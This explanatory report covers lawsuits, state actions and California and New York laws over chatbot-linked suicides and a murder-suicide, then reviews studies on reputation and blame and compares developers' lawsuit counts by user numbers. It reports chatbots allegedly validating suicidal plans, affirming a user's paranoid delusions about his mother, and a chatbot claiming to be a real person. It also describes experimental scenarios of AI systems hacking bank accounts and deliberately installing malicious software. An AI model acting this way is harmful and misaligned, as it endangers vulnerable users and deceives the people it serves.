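If courts applied Minnesota's distinction to chatbots, the practical information that Adam Raine allegedly received would get less protection than the replies that validated his feelings. Mathias Habib's family would have the hardest case, since their main complaint is about a philosophical conversation. But Minnesota and Massachusetts were prosecuting people. A court might be more willing to allow a civil suit about product design, or might decide that text with no human author isn't speech.

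The argument has since come up in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The widow of a man who died there argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### Does Section 230 apply?

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, an online service is not treated as the publisher of information that someone else provides. This is why people harmed by a post on a social network can rarely sue the network over the post itself. The protection does not cover material that the company helped create.

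A chatbot's maker can argue that the model only recombines other people's writing in response to a user's request, somewhat as a search engine displays extracts from websites. This argument might work for a reply that quotes a web page, but it is much less convincing for a personal message, because no third party wrote the replies that advised Adam Raine not to confide in his mother. Character.AI has a slightly stronger argument because its users write the descriptions of many characters, but its model still composes what those characters say.

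Character.AI did not raise Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Garcia's suit, so Conway had no reason to rule on it. NBC News reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had included Section 230 among its defences against the Raines.

Atkins (2025), in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*, reports that a California judge again rejected the Section 230 defence in suits against social media companies over young users' mental health, and sent three of the suits to bellwether trials, which test how juries respond to typical cases. Social networks have a stronger claim to Section 230 than OpenAI does because they mostly display other people's posts. If they can't use it against claims about the design of their apps, OpenAI will probably struggle to do so too. The ruling does not bind the judge in the ChatGPT cases, though, and a higher court could disagree.

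### Did the chatbot cause the death?

In a California civil case, a family has to show that the chatbot was more likely than not a substantial factor in the death, though not necessarily the only one. This is easier than showing that Adam Raine would otherwise be alive today, as Jay Edelson has promised to do.

Courts have long been reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's suicide. They traditionally treated suicide as a free act, so they did not consider an earlier wrong to be the legal cause of the death. They make exceptions, for example when the defendant had a special duty to protect the person, as a hospital does with a patient, or when the defendant's wrong caused the mental state that led to the death. The families' lawyers need to show that a chatbot case fits one of these exceptions or persuade a court that the traditional rule makes no sense for a product that was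 discussing suicide with the user at the time.

OpenAI's answer to the Raines' lawsuit blames Adam's earlier history and his misuse of ChatGPT, as Kang (2025) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. These two arguments are in tension, since if misuse contributed to the death, the replies he obtained through it presumably did too. The misuse defence may still succeed in part, because California juries can divide responsibility between the parties and reduce the damages accordingly.

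Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. OpenAI can still dispute that ChatGPT caused a death, or that anyone could have foreseen it.

### Failure to warn and the Soelberg killings

A maker must normally warn about dangers that it knew or should have known about and that ordinary users would not recognise. Two lawsuits over events on the same August day in Connecticut centre on what OpenAI knew about different dangers.

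Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, lived in Greenwich with his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams. Fortune (2025) reports that police said he killed her and then himself in early August 2025. By then he had allegedly spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT and had posted some of the conversations on social media. According to the complaints, ChatGPT told him he was not crazy, agreed that people he knew were trying to assassinate him, and validated his belief that his mother was targeting him. Soelberg chose what to post, so he may have left out replies that challenged him.

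Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a California state court on 11 December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT intensified the delusions of her son, Soelberg, and directed them at her. Soelberg's estate filed a separate case over his suicide in federal court on 29 December. In March 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause that case, arguing that it largely overlapped with the state case.

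On 13 April, Chief District Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request that the federal court step aside for the state case. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that he accused the company of "repeatedly misstat[ing] the law" on when a federal court should do so. He also had "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle the federal one, according to Daily Journal (2026). Whether ChatGPT encouraged Soelberg to harm himself is a separate question from whether it encouraged him to harm his mother, and OpenAI may have known more about one risk than the other.

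That reasoning matters beyond timing, because a company that knew its chatbot could respond badly to suicidal users might not have known that the chatbot could turn a deluded user against a relative, and a warning about one danger would not cover the other. But Seeborg did not decide what OpenAI knew or whether it should have warned anyone. His five-page order means only that two courts will examine the same conversations and could reach different conclusions.

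A warning would probably have done little for Soelberg, who allegedly trusted ChatGPT over his family. It might have been more useful to the people around him, and to the parents of teenagers in other suits, who say they did not know that a homework tool could become a confidant. For an adult already absorbed in a delusion, the claim that ChatGPT's design was defective makes more sense than the claim that OpenAI should have added a warning.

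Families of shooting victims are making a separate claim that OpenAI should have warned the police or the people in danger. In September 2026, the company filed dozens of motions to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026).

### The January 2026 settlements

In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google told the court that they had agreed to settle Garcia's case, along with suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms.

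Companies often settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial even when they expect to win, so a settlement isn't an admission of liability. But the defendants in Garcia had particular reasons to worry. The Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represented Garcia, said Conway found it sufficiently alleged that Google had significantly assisted Character.AI and knew about the product's dangers. The group also emphasised that she refused to dismiss the claims against the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. A trial would have exposed the two men and a very wealthy company to a verdict, and probably made internal documents public.

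The settlement compensated the families sooner than a trial and appeals would have. But it left the main questions unanswered, including whether the chatbot's words were speech and whether they contributed to Setzer's death.

### The coordinated proceeding in San Francisco

The OpenAI cases are now more likely to resolve those questions. Most of them are part of *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431), a coordinated proceeding in which one California judge handles related suits from different courts before trial. Each family keeps its own suit, unlike in a class action.

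Lawyers for seven plaintiffs petitioned the court in November 2025 to coordinate eight suits, including the Raines'. By the hearing on 30 January 2026, others had asked to join. The San Francisco Superior Court's order of 3 February lists twelve suits. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts thirteen, probably because the plaintiffs' lawyers had added another suit to a list they emailed to the court. Judge Stephen Murphy left that suit out because he had no evidence that they had given proper notice of it.

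OpenAI supported coordination. Matthew Raine and First County Bank, which represents Suzanne Adams's estate, opposed it. They may have objected because of the delay. The order paused all twelve suits until a new judge took over, and barred further motions about evidence or the adequacy of the complaints. The Raines had sued months before the others and already had OpenAI's answer, so joining the group meant waiting for everybody else. OpenAI would gain time and have to argue each point only once.

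The twelve coordinated suits involve different kinds of harm. The Raine, Shamblin, Enneking and Gordon families are suing over suicides. Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin are suing over harm they suffered themselves, and Adams's estate is suing over a killing. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises the alleged harms as reinforced delusions, endorsement of suicidal thoughts and information about self-harm. All the plaintiffs call GPT-4o defective, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. A judge can therefore examine OpenAI's safety testing once for everyone, but would still have to consider causation separately for each person.

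The proceeding had about two dozen suits by late July, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, with one more as liaison and a six-member steering committee. He warned them to work "without undue disagreement or delay", as quoted in MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), and said he would replace members of the team if they did not cooperate. Four more suits followed on 14 October, including the Habib family's, and their lawyers expect those to join the proceeding.

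The number of suits, like the totals in the incident databases, does not measure how dangerous ChatGPT is. Coordinating the suits makes it cheaper for a new family to sue, because other lawyers have already done much of the common work.

The proceeding was still in its preliminary stages when KQED covered it on 1 December 2026, with no reported trial date or ruling on whether the claims can go to a jury. Swift reported in July that the litigation could last for years.

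### Florida's investigation and lawsuit

Prosecutors and state governments can act without waiting for these cases. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two men and wounded several other people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Investigators later found that the accused, a student there, had used ChatGPT before the shooting. He allegedly asked it about guns and when the campus would be busy.

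Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. He said that a person who had given the same answers would face a murder charge. Florida law treats someone who helps or advises a criminal as though they had committed the crime, but only if they meant it to happen. Someone who answered factual questions without knowing about the plan would normally not be guilty. A chatbot has no intent in the legal sense, so prosecutors would have to show that OpenAI's staff intended the crime or were criminally reckless about a known danger. OpenAI's defence in the widow's civil case, which Law360 reported, would apply here too. No charge against OpenAI had been reported by early December.

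Uthmeier's civil suit, filed on 1 June, is easier to win. It brings ten counts under consumer protection law and seeks to hold Altman personally liable, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). The case spent part of the summer in federal court before a judge in Fort Pierce returned it to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). That was a procedural win for Florida and did not decide the merits.

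Later that month Uthmeier went further and asked the court to stop OpenAI's development work, Rohrer (2026) reports in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*. Such an order would affect people far outside Florida, and a judge would probably want strong proof that narrower measures, such as a ban on particular advertising claims or stricter rules for minors, could not protect Floridians. No ruling on the request had been reported by early December.

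### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, compared the complaints and found that the states share the same lawyers and that long passages are identical. The suits are therefore closer to a single set of allegations than to eight independent investigations.

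The states mainly allege that OpenAI described its products as safe, especially to parents, when they were not. They point to cases in which ChatGPT allegedly promoted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice or encouraged delusions. They also say the company created a false impression of safety through its nonprofit origins, an unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research, and age ratings of 12+ and 13+ for its app. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. Some claims have little to do with conversations, such as Iowa's separate count about testing autonomous agents.

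A state that sues OpenAI over false safety claims avoids several of the legal obstacles that families face. It generally doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, only that OpenAI misled consumers about something important to them. It doesn't matter much whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, since deceptive advertising of either is illegal. Section 230 gives OpenAI little protection because the company wrote its own advertising, and the First Amendment does not protect false commercial claims.

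However, the states have to identify statements specific enough to be false. A promise that ChatGPT will never discuss suicide methods with a child would be easy to test, but a statement that OpenAI takes safety seriously is closer to ordinary promotion, since a company can take safety seriously and still fail. Bernard and Hendrix note that the complaints also accuse OpenAI of falsely calling the product "trustworthy and reliable", a phrase a court may consider too vague.

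The October suits resemble the states' earlier claims against Meta over social media, which ended in a settlement in August 2026. Counting Florida's suit, nine state courts could now decide similar claims, and a loss in one would not end the others. That gives OpenAI a strong reason to negotiate, even if it expects to win most of them. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, also under consumer protection law.

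### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The companies also had to explain how they make money from engagement and what they tell parents about the risks.

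The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without suspecting any particular company of breaking the law, so receiving an order is not an accusation. But companies have to answer, and the agency can use what it learns in a later case. The inquiry could produce comparable information from several companies at once, which the lawsuits rarely do.

### Laws for companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as a system that can give human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. This is broader than the term's usual meaning, a chatbot sold for friendship or romance. The law exempts systems that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, but people use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for far more than that, so the law arguably covers them.

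An operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. It may not let the chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and it must publish that protocol. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material in chats with users it knows are minors.

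Anyone injured by a violation of the California law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Families can do this whether or not a chatbot counts as a product. Most of the deaths in the current lawsuits happened in 2025 or earlier, before the law took effect. Mathias Habib died after it took effect, but he lived in Lebanon, so a court would have to decide whether the law protected him.

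SB 243 works best against a chatbot that never mentions help. It is less clear what the law would have changed for Adam Raine, whom ChatGPT referred to crisis resources many times, or for Sophie Rottenberg. A court could read the duty to prevent suicide content strictly and find that an operator violates the law if its protocol repeatedly fails. It could also find that an operator complies by having a reasonable protocol and following it.

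From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. A high number could mean good detection, more distressed users or many false alarms. A count of harmful replies would be more informative, but the law does not require operators to keep one.

New York's law on AI companions took effect slightly earlier, in November 2025. It also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and it requires that adults, too, be reminded that the chatbot is not human. The state's attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Families of New York users cannot rely on a right to sue like California's, but the state can act before anyone is harmed.

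## How a company's reputation changes the blame it receives

Public blame can vary with a company's reputation, while New York's law on AI companions sets the same maximum penalty for every operator. Most people who read about a chatbot's part in a death cannot see the chat log, so they may rely on what they already believe about the company. Research on other industries has found that a good reputation can either reduce or increase the blame a company receives for a failure.

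### When a good name protects

Researchers who study corporate crises use the term "halo effect" for the protection that a good reputation gives a company. Page, a researcher who ran an experiment on the effect with a colleague, says in UConn Today's *When Navigating a Timeline Full of Crises* that "the reputational cost of a crisis goes down" because people already have an attitude towards the organisation when they hear the news.

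*A goodwill shield for crisis communication* describes an experiment in which participants read an introduction to a fictional company, rated how socially responsible it seemed, and then read about a crisis. Those who thought well of the company beforehand rated its reputation higher afterwards, because they saw the company as more virtuous and the crisis as less offensive.

A good reputation gives a company only limited protection. In earlier experiments, researchers had trouble producing this halo effect, and when they succeeded, it helped only organisations with very favourable reputations. It also seemed to protect an organisation's image without persuading people that the organisation was less responsible. That would matter in a chatbot case, because a jury has to decide whether the company was responsible.

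Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2008), in *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value*, looked for a similar effect in the stock market. They examined 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003 using an event study, which compares a share price's movement around a piece of news with its normal movement. Companies that had done good works for society at large got an "insurance-like" benefit when they faced such actions, but good works aimed at a company's own trading partners brought no such benefit.

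By analogy, an AI company might earn more protection from blame by publishing safety research that everyone can use than by treating its business customers well. But share prices are an indirect measure of blame. Investors care about fines and lost sales, so a smaller fall may only mean they expected a milder penalty.

### When a good name hurts

People also expect more from a company with a good reputation and may punish it for disappointing them. *The Liability of Good Reputation* (Rhee and Haunschild, 2006) tested this idea against the halo effect, using car recalls in the United States from 1975 to 1999. Carmakers with good reputations suffered a larger market penalty for recalls than other carmakers did.

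The penalty for carmakers was smaller when few other makes had an equally good reputation, which suggests that part of it comes from buyers switching to another respected make. Chatbot users can switch even more easily, since several companies offer capable general assistants and opening an account takes minutes. Specialist carmakers with a focused product identity also suffered less. A companion app with devoted users might have some of that protection, although cars are only a loose comparison.

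A product's reputation can also differ from its maker's. Majid and Rhee (2018) found in *Firm/product reputation and new-product recalls* that the two reputations can have contrasting effects after a recall. Many people know a chatbot's name better than its maker's, so a study that measured only the company's reputation could miss much of what shapes their reaction.

The results on good works and on cars may be compatible, because a good reputation probably helps a company more when the failure is unrelated to what people admire it for. A recall contradicts a carmaker's reputation for quality, but a tax dispute would not contradict a company's reputation for supporting local schools. The car results are the closer comparison for a developer known for safety, because a reply that encourages suicide contradicts that reputation.

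A more severe crisis probably weakens the halo too. In the experiment with the fictional company, the halo worked partly by making the crisis seem less offensive, which is harder when someone has died. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) describes an experiment by Hong in which 248 people read about car accidents. Participants blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, and more severe accidents increased the blame.

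### Why people may not forgive a chatbot

Reactions also depend on whether an algorithm or a person made the error. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) reports eight experiments on how this affects people's judgement of an organisation. In a preliminary study of 403 people, some read that an investment company had lost its customers' money. They viewed the company more favourably if an algorithm had made the error (an average rating of 4.55) than if a financial manager had (3.63). When there was no error, the use of an algorithm made no significant difference.

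Srinivasan and Abi's explanation is that people think an algorithm has less capacity to intend and act, so they hold it less responsible. This leniency disappeared when the algorithm or its task seemed more human:

| Error | Simpler algorithm or task | More human-like algorithm or task | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment losses, with or without the name "Charles" for the algorithm | 4.25 | 3.74 | 3.63 |
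| Offensive posts on Twitter, with or without machine learning | 4.76 | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| Unfair university admissions, based on test scores or on personality | 4.46 | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| Poor fashion advice, without or with customer interaction | 3.82 | 3.41 | 3.48 |

The last column gives people's attitude after a human made the corresponding error. For the bottom two rows, those figures come from the personality and interactive versions. In the admissions case, people judged the university more harshly when an algorithm assessing personality made the mistake than when its staff made the same one.

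Today's chatbots usually have names, learn from data, respond to what the user writes and handle questions that call for personal judgement. Their makers therefore have little reason to expect the leniency that people show towards a simple program. However, Srinivasan and Abi tested these four features separately, so their results don't show whether a system with all of them would attract even more blame.

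When people blame an AI system, they don't necessarily excuse the company. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they rated the system's blame at 78.4 and the user's at 45. They compared only those two, so we can't tell from this result how much they would have blamed the developer.

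In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, participants distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company when explaining who might be responsible for an error. Manoli and her co-authors cite an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 participants blamed an AI system less than a person or a corporation for a harmful decision. Stuart and Kneer argue that people look for a human to hold responsible when an AI system causes harm. If they are right, people who think a chatbot cannot be guilty may focus more on its maker.

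### When one chatbot's failure damages others

A developer's reputation also depends on failures at other companies. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) studied this in 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In one, 205 people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas who lost many of her hours of home care. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and the others read that a person had.

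The participants then rated how likely another algorithm or person, employed by Kentucky, was to miscalculate. On a seven-point scale, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. People with a background in technology showed a similar gap. In another experiment, the gap did not depend on participants' scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms. Longoni and her colleagues found that people generalised more from algorithms because they thought algorithms were more similar to one another than people are.

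They also compared algorithms with brands. After reading about an error, participants rated the likelihood of a similar one at 5.14 for another algorithm and 4.21 for another brand. This suggests that the way a chatbot incident is described could affect which companies it damages. People may lose trust in every chatbot if they see a harmful reply as a failure of AI, but more of the damage should stay with one company if they see the reply as a result of bad management.

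The gap fell from 0.89 points to 0.19 when Longoni and her colleagues told participants that the algorithms differed from one another. A developer known for safety could therefore protect itself from its rivals' failures by persuading people that its chatbot is different. But that would also raise expectations, and the car research suggests that people would then blame the company more if its own chatbot failed.

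Human oversight has a similarly mixed effect. In another of the experiments, participants rated a further error as less likely when a person would finalise the algorithm's decisions (4.30) than when the algorithm worked alone (5.39). But when Srinivasan and Abi asked people about a car recall caused by an algorithm, respondents preferred a company that promised more technological supervision (4.71) to one that promised more supervision by managers (4.13).

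Participants in one experiment judged whether the next decision would be right, while those in the other gave their opinion of the company. More human review might reassure the public about a chatbot's next user without improving its maker's image. It could also expose the company to new blame, because a company cannot attribute its own staff's decisions to a machine. Critics blame OpenAI, for example, for deciding not to alert the police after it had reviewed and banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account.

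Manoli and colleagues found that one AI system's misconduct can affect people's opinion of all AI systems. In their first experiment, 720 people read about either a chatbot or a human assistant that installed software at work. The software was either ordinary or malicious, and the assistant installed the malicious software deliberately, as an excuse for falling behind. Participants then rated how likely assistants of the same kind were to behave immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7. The misconduct raised the average rating from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbots and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants, but the difference between these increases was not statistically significant.

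The second experiment, with 684 participants, named the assistant Ezal and asked about AI systems or humans in general. Misconduct by an AI called Ezal raised the rating for all AI systems from 2.51 to 3.61, while misconduct by a human called Ezal hardly changed the rating for humanity (4.05 to 4.15). Participants judged Ezal itself slightly less harshly when it was an AI (5.17) than when it was a human (5.58). People can therefore be more lenient towards an AI that does wrong than towards a human, yet lose more trust in other AI systems than in other humans.

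### The same reply from two companies

Suppose there are two chatbot companies, Alder and Birch. Alder publishes its safety tests and has delayed products because of them. Birch advertises a chatbot with few restrictions. Each company's chatbot tells a suicidal user that nobody at a crisis line would understand him, and both users later die. The conversations are identical, and the same safeguards failed in both.

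If the halo effect is stronger, Birch will get more of the blame, because people will see its reply as a natural result of its policies and Alder's as a lapse by a company that tries to be careful. Alder will get more of the blame if broken expectations matter more. It encouraged families to think its chatbot was safe, and some may have relied on that, so it might look hypocritical as well as careless. Birch's reply would surprise nobody who had seen its advertising.

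Both predictions can be partly right, because a company can lose more trust than its rival and still be the more trusted of the two. Suppose people initially think there is a 90% chance that Alder is careful and a 30% chance that Birch is. Suppose also that a careless company is five times as likely as a careful one to have such an incident. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in light of new evidence, then gives these results:

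| Chance that the company is careful | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Before any incident | 90% | 30% |
| After one incident | 64% | 8% |
| After two incidents | 26% | 2% |

One incident lowers trust in Alder by 26 percentage points and in Birch by 22, but people still trust Alder far more. A second incident lowers trust in Alder by another 38 points, to below Birch's starting level. Repeated incidents do so much damage because each new one makes it harder to believe that the earlier one was an accident.

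The calculation covers only beliefs about how careful each company is. Any anger at Alder for breaking its promises would add to the blame. The calculation also assumes both companies have the same number of users. If Alder had ten times as many, two incidents would be much weaker evidence of carelessness, but people who see only the headlines may not account for this.

Reputation may also change why people blame a company. In the experiment *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors judge whether a victim, a user and the company that deployed an AI system each caused the harm, intended it, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. Participants read that a duty to prevent harm can come from a role, a promise or an earlier warning.

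Under this scheme, Alder's promises would strengthen the argument that it should have prevented the death, and its expertise would suggest that it could have. Birch has made fewer promises, but its choice to loosen the rules makes the harm look more like a risk it accepted. Neither company's reputation changes what the chatbot wrote or whether the reply contributed to the death. A juror who considered the four questions separately might blame the companies equally but for different reasons.

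The mock-juror experiment can't test this prediction, because it refers to the AI system and its deployer only as "Z". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) also leaves the business unnamed in one scenario, in which a small restaurant's chatbot gives a customer wrong information about allergies. The most direct test would show people the same chat log and change only the developer's name. The researchers would need to ask separately how much blame the company deserved and how far people's opinion of it had fallen, since Alder might do better on one question and worse on the other.

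### How far the findings apply to a death

Reputation could matter more in the chatbot lawsuits than in car recalls, because people have fewer established facts to go on. A recall usually starts with a defect that the maker or a regulator has acknowledged. In the chatbot lawsuits, the companies dispute both the defect and its role in the death, and the public sees mostly excerpts that one side has chosen. This reliance on reputation could help a trusted company at first and hurt it later if the full chat log supports the family.

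The car research also measures a market penalty, which is different from moral blame. Customers may leave a carmaker because they worry about repairs or resale value. People may keep using a chatbot after a death they blame on its developer, especially if they think they are not at risk themselves. User numbers would then be a poor measure of how much the public blamed the developer.

Most of the experiments on algorithms involved harms much smaller than a suicide, such as lost money, offensive posts or unsuitable clothes. Participants usually read a short description and answered at once, often about a company they had never heard of. A real company builds its reputation over years, and people may follow a lawsuit against it for months. The size of the effects in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to reactions after such a death. The idea that a failure damages a company more when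 it contradicts its reputation is more likely to apply, because it does not depend on the kind of product.

Hong's experiment involved severe harm, but a crash is much more clearly connected to an injury than a chatbot's replies are to a suicide. When a death has several possible causes, a company's reputation may influence whether people think its chatbot contributed at all, before they consider how much to blame the company.

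## Whether developers have been treated differently

Experiments with invented companies cannot show how the public has treated the real ones. OpenAI faces far more lawsuits over its chatbot than any rival, while Anthropic seems to face none over a user's suicide. Favouritism could explain part of that gap, but so could differences in user numbers, type of product, chatbot safety and how much each company discloses.

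### Lawsuits, official action and tone

In November 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks lawsuits against AI companies, counted 13 product liability suits over chatbots in the United States. Eight were against OpenAI, seven of them filed on the same day. The other five were against Character.AI and Google, over Character.AI's characters. OpenAI's share has grown since then. Focal News counts 33 suits in the California coordinated proceeding alone, while reports mention only a few over Google's Gemini. Jonathan Gavalas's father brought one of the Gemini suits, and a North Carolina couple brought another. The couple allege that Gemini on a school-issued laptop drew their 13-year-old daughter into a "life-threatening obsession", according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

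| Developer | Lawsuits over harm linked to its chatbots | Official action over its chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33 in one California proceeding, and others elsewhere | Suits by nine states and British Columbia, a criminal investigation in Florida, an FTC order |
| Character.AI | At least five, several of them now settled | A suit by Kentucky, an FTC order |
| Google | Co-defendant in Character.AI cases, and at least two suits over Gemini | An FTC order to its parent company |
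| Meta | None in the November 2025 count | An FTC order, a Senate investigation |
| xAI | No reported wrongful-death suit | An FTC order, a California investigation |
| Anthropic | No reported wrongful-death suit over a suicide | No FTC order in the 2025 inquiry |

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general also sent a warning letter to 13 AI companies, including all six of these, asking them to strengthen protections for children and against sycophancy.

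Meta faced serious consequences without many lawsuits. In August 2025 Reuters reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man with periods of confusion. He fell while hurrying to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot character that had told him she was real. Reuters also described an internal policy that appeared to allow romantic conversations with minors. Meta said it would retrain its chatbots, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation.

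The evidence that no wrongful-death suit names Claude comes partly from a law firm looking for such cases. Morgan & Morgan's *Claude Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026), a page inviting families to contact the firm, acknowledged in August that there did not appear to be a widely reported suit alleging that Claude caused a child's suicide. That statement doesn't cover adults, but no adult case seems to have been reported by early December either. The Raines' law firm, Edelson (2026), mentions lawsuits "involving" Claude, but its definition of an AI lawsuit includes copyright claims, so the remark is not evidence of a death case.

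Plaintiffs and state officials use the harshest language, and they use it about several companies. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) used the phrase "Willful, Dangerous, Reckless, and Unlawful Conduct" in its headline. A complaint against Character.AI accused the company's programmers of designing a product that would "abuse and molest children", according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025). Iowa's attorney general accused OpenAI of "coaching" people towards suicide, and both families suing Google over Gemini use the same verb. The tone seems to depend more on the type of document and the seriousness of the allegation than on the company.

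OpenAI has suggested that the states are singling it out. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes its call for policies that cover "the entire AI industry — not just one company". The article also notes that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. OpenAI has a point, because the states sued only one company that day, and other developers' chatbots have done worse in tests. But a state that wants to protect as many residents as possible has good reason to begin with the most popular chatbot. States have also pursued other technology companies on a larger scale. In 2023, forty-two attorneys general joined litigation against Meta over social media, and the states later won $942 million.

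### The number of users

A popular chatbot will have more incidents than an obscure one even if the two are equally safe. Suppose one company has 800 million users and 20 incidents, and a second company, whose chatbot is just as dangerous, has 20 million users. The second company has a fortieth of the users, so it should expect 20 / 40 = 0.5 incidents. If incidents are rare and independent, the chance that it has none is e^(−0.5), or about 61%.

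Even a much more dangerous chatbot could have no incidents by chance. If the smaller company's product were three times as dangerous, the expected number of incidents would be 1.5, and there would still be a 22% chance of none.

The 33 coordinated suits and ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users allow a similar calculation with real figures. Claude's user numbers below are assumptions, and the table shows what would happen if Claude attracted suits at the same rate per user as ChatGPT:

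| Assumed number of Claude users | Expected suits | Chance of no suits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 0.7 | 48% |
| 50 million | 1.8 | 16% |
| 100 million | 3.7 | 3% |

The lack of lawsuits over Claude would therefore mean little if it had 20 million users and quite a lot if it had 100 million. Even then, it could reflect how people use Claude or lawyers' priorities, as well as Claude's safety.

The same method suggests that Character.AI, not OpenAI, has faced the most suits relative to its number of users. Character.AI reported about 20 million monthly users in 2025, so its five suits were one for every 4 million users. OpenAI's eight suits were one for every 100 million of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time. Character.AI's rate was 25 times as high, and the difference would be larger if both companies' users were counted weekly or both monthly.

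User numbers do not so easily explain why Google had faced no suits over Gemini by autumn 2025, when it put the chatbot's monthly users at about 650 million. At ChatGPT's rate of suits per user, the expected number by then would have been 6.5, and the chance of none about 0.2%. That estimate of the chance is too low, because many monthly users open an app only occasionally and because suits are not independent. The seven that lawyers filed against OpenAI on one day are closer to a single event. If they count as one, the expected number for Gemini falls to 1.6 and the chance of none rises to 20%.

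Meta is a similar case. In May 2025 it claimed a billion monthly users for Meta AI, more than ChatGPT had each week. Yet the November count included no product liability suit against Meta, so something besides the number of users must affect who gets sued.

### The kind of product

User counts include both someone who asks Meta AI for a restaurant recommendation in WhatsApp and someone who talks to a Character.AI character for hours every night. The second person has far more opportunities to receive a harmful reply and is more likely to trust it. Character.AI also attracted many teenagers, whose parents can sue on their behalf and whose deaths get more attention. These differences could explain much of Character.AI's high rate of lawsuits.

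The kind of product Anthropic sells also helps explain why the FTC left it out of its 2025 inquiry, which concerned chatbots that act as companions and their effects on children and teenagers. Anthropic requires Claude's users to be adults and sells Claude largely for work. Some teenagers use it anyway, and the age rule in the terms of use doesn't protect them, but an agency with limited staff could reasonably begin with products that children were openly using.

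This explanation accounts less well for the gap between ChatGPT and Claude. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that 2.9% of Claude conversations involved emotional matters such as advice, coaching or companionship. A study by OpenAI and outside economists found that relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. The categories differ, so the figures do not show that people confide in Claude more, but they give little support to the idea that people confide in ChatGPT and use Claude only for work. ChatGPT has far more personal conversations mainly because its hundreds of millions of users have far more conversations overall.

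Google's position may change if schools give children access to Gemini. In the North Carolina case, the family neither chose nor installed the chatbot. Parents in that situation have less reason to know about the risk, and the company has more reason to expect young users.

### Actual safety

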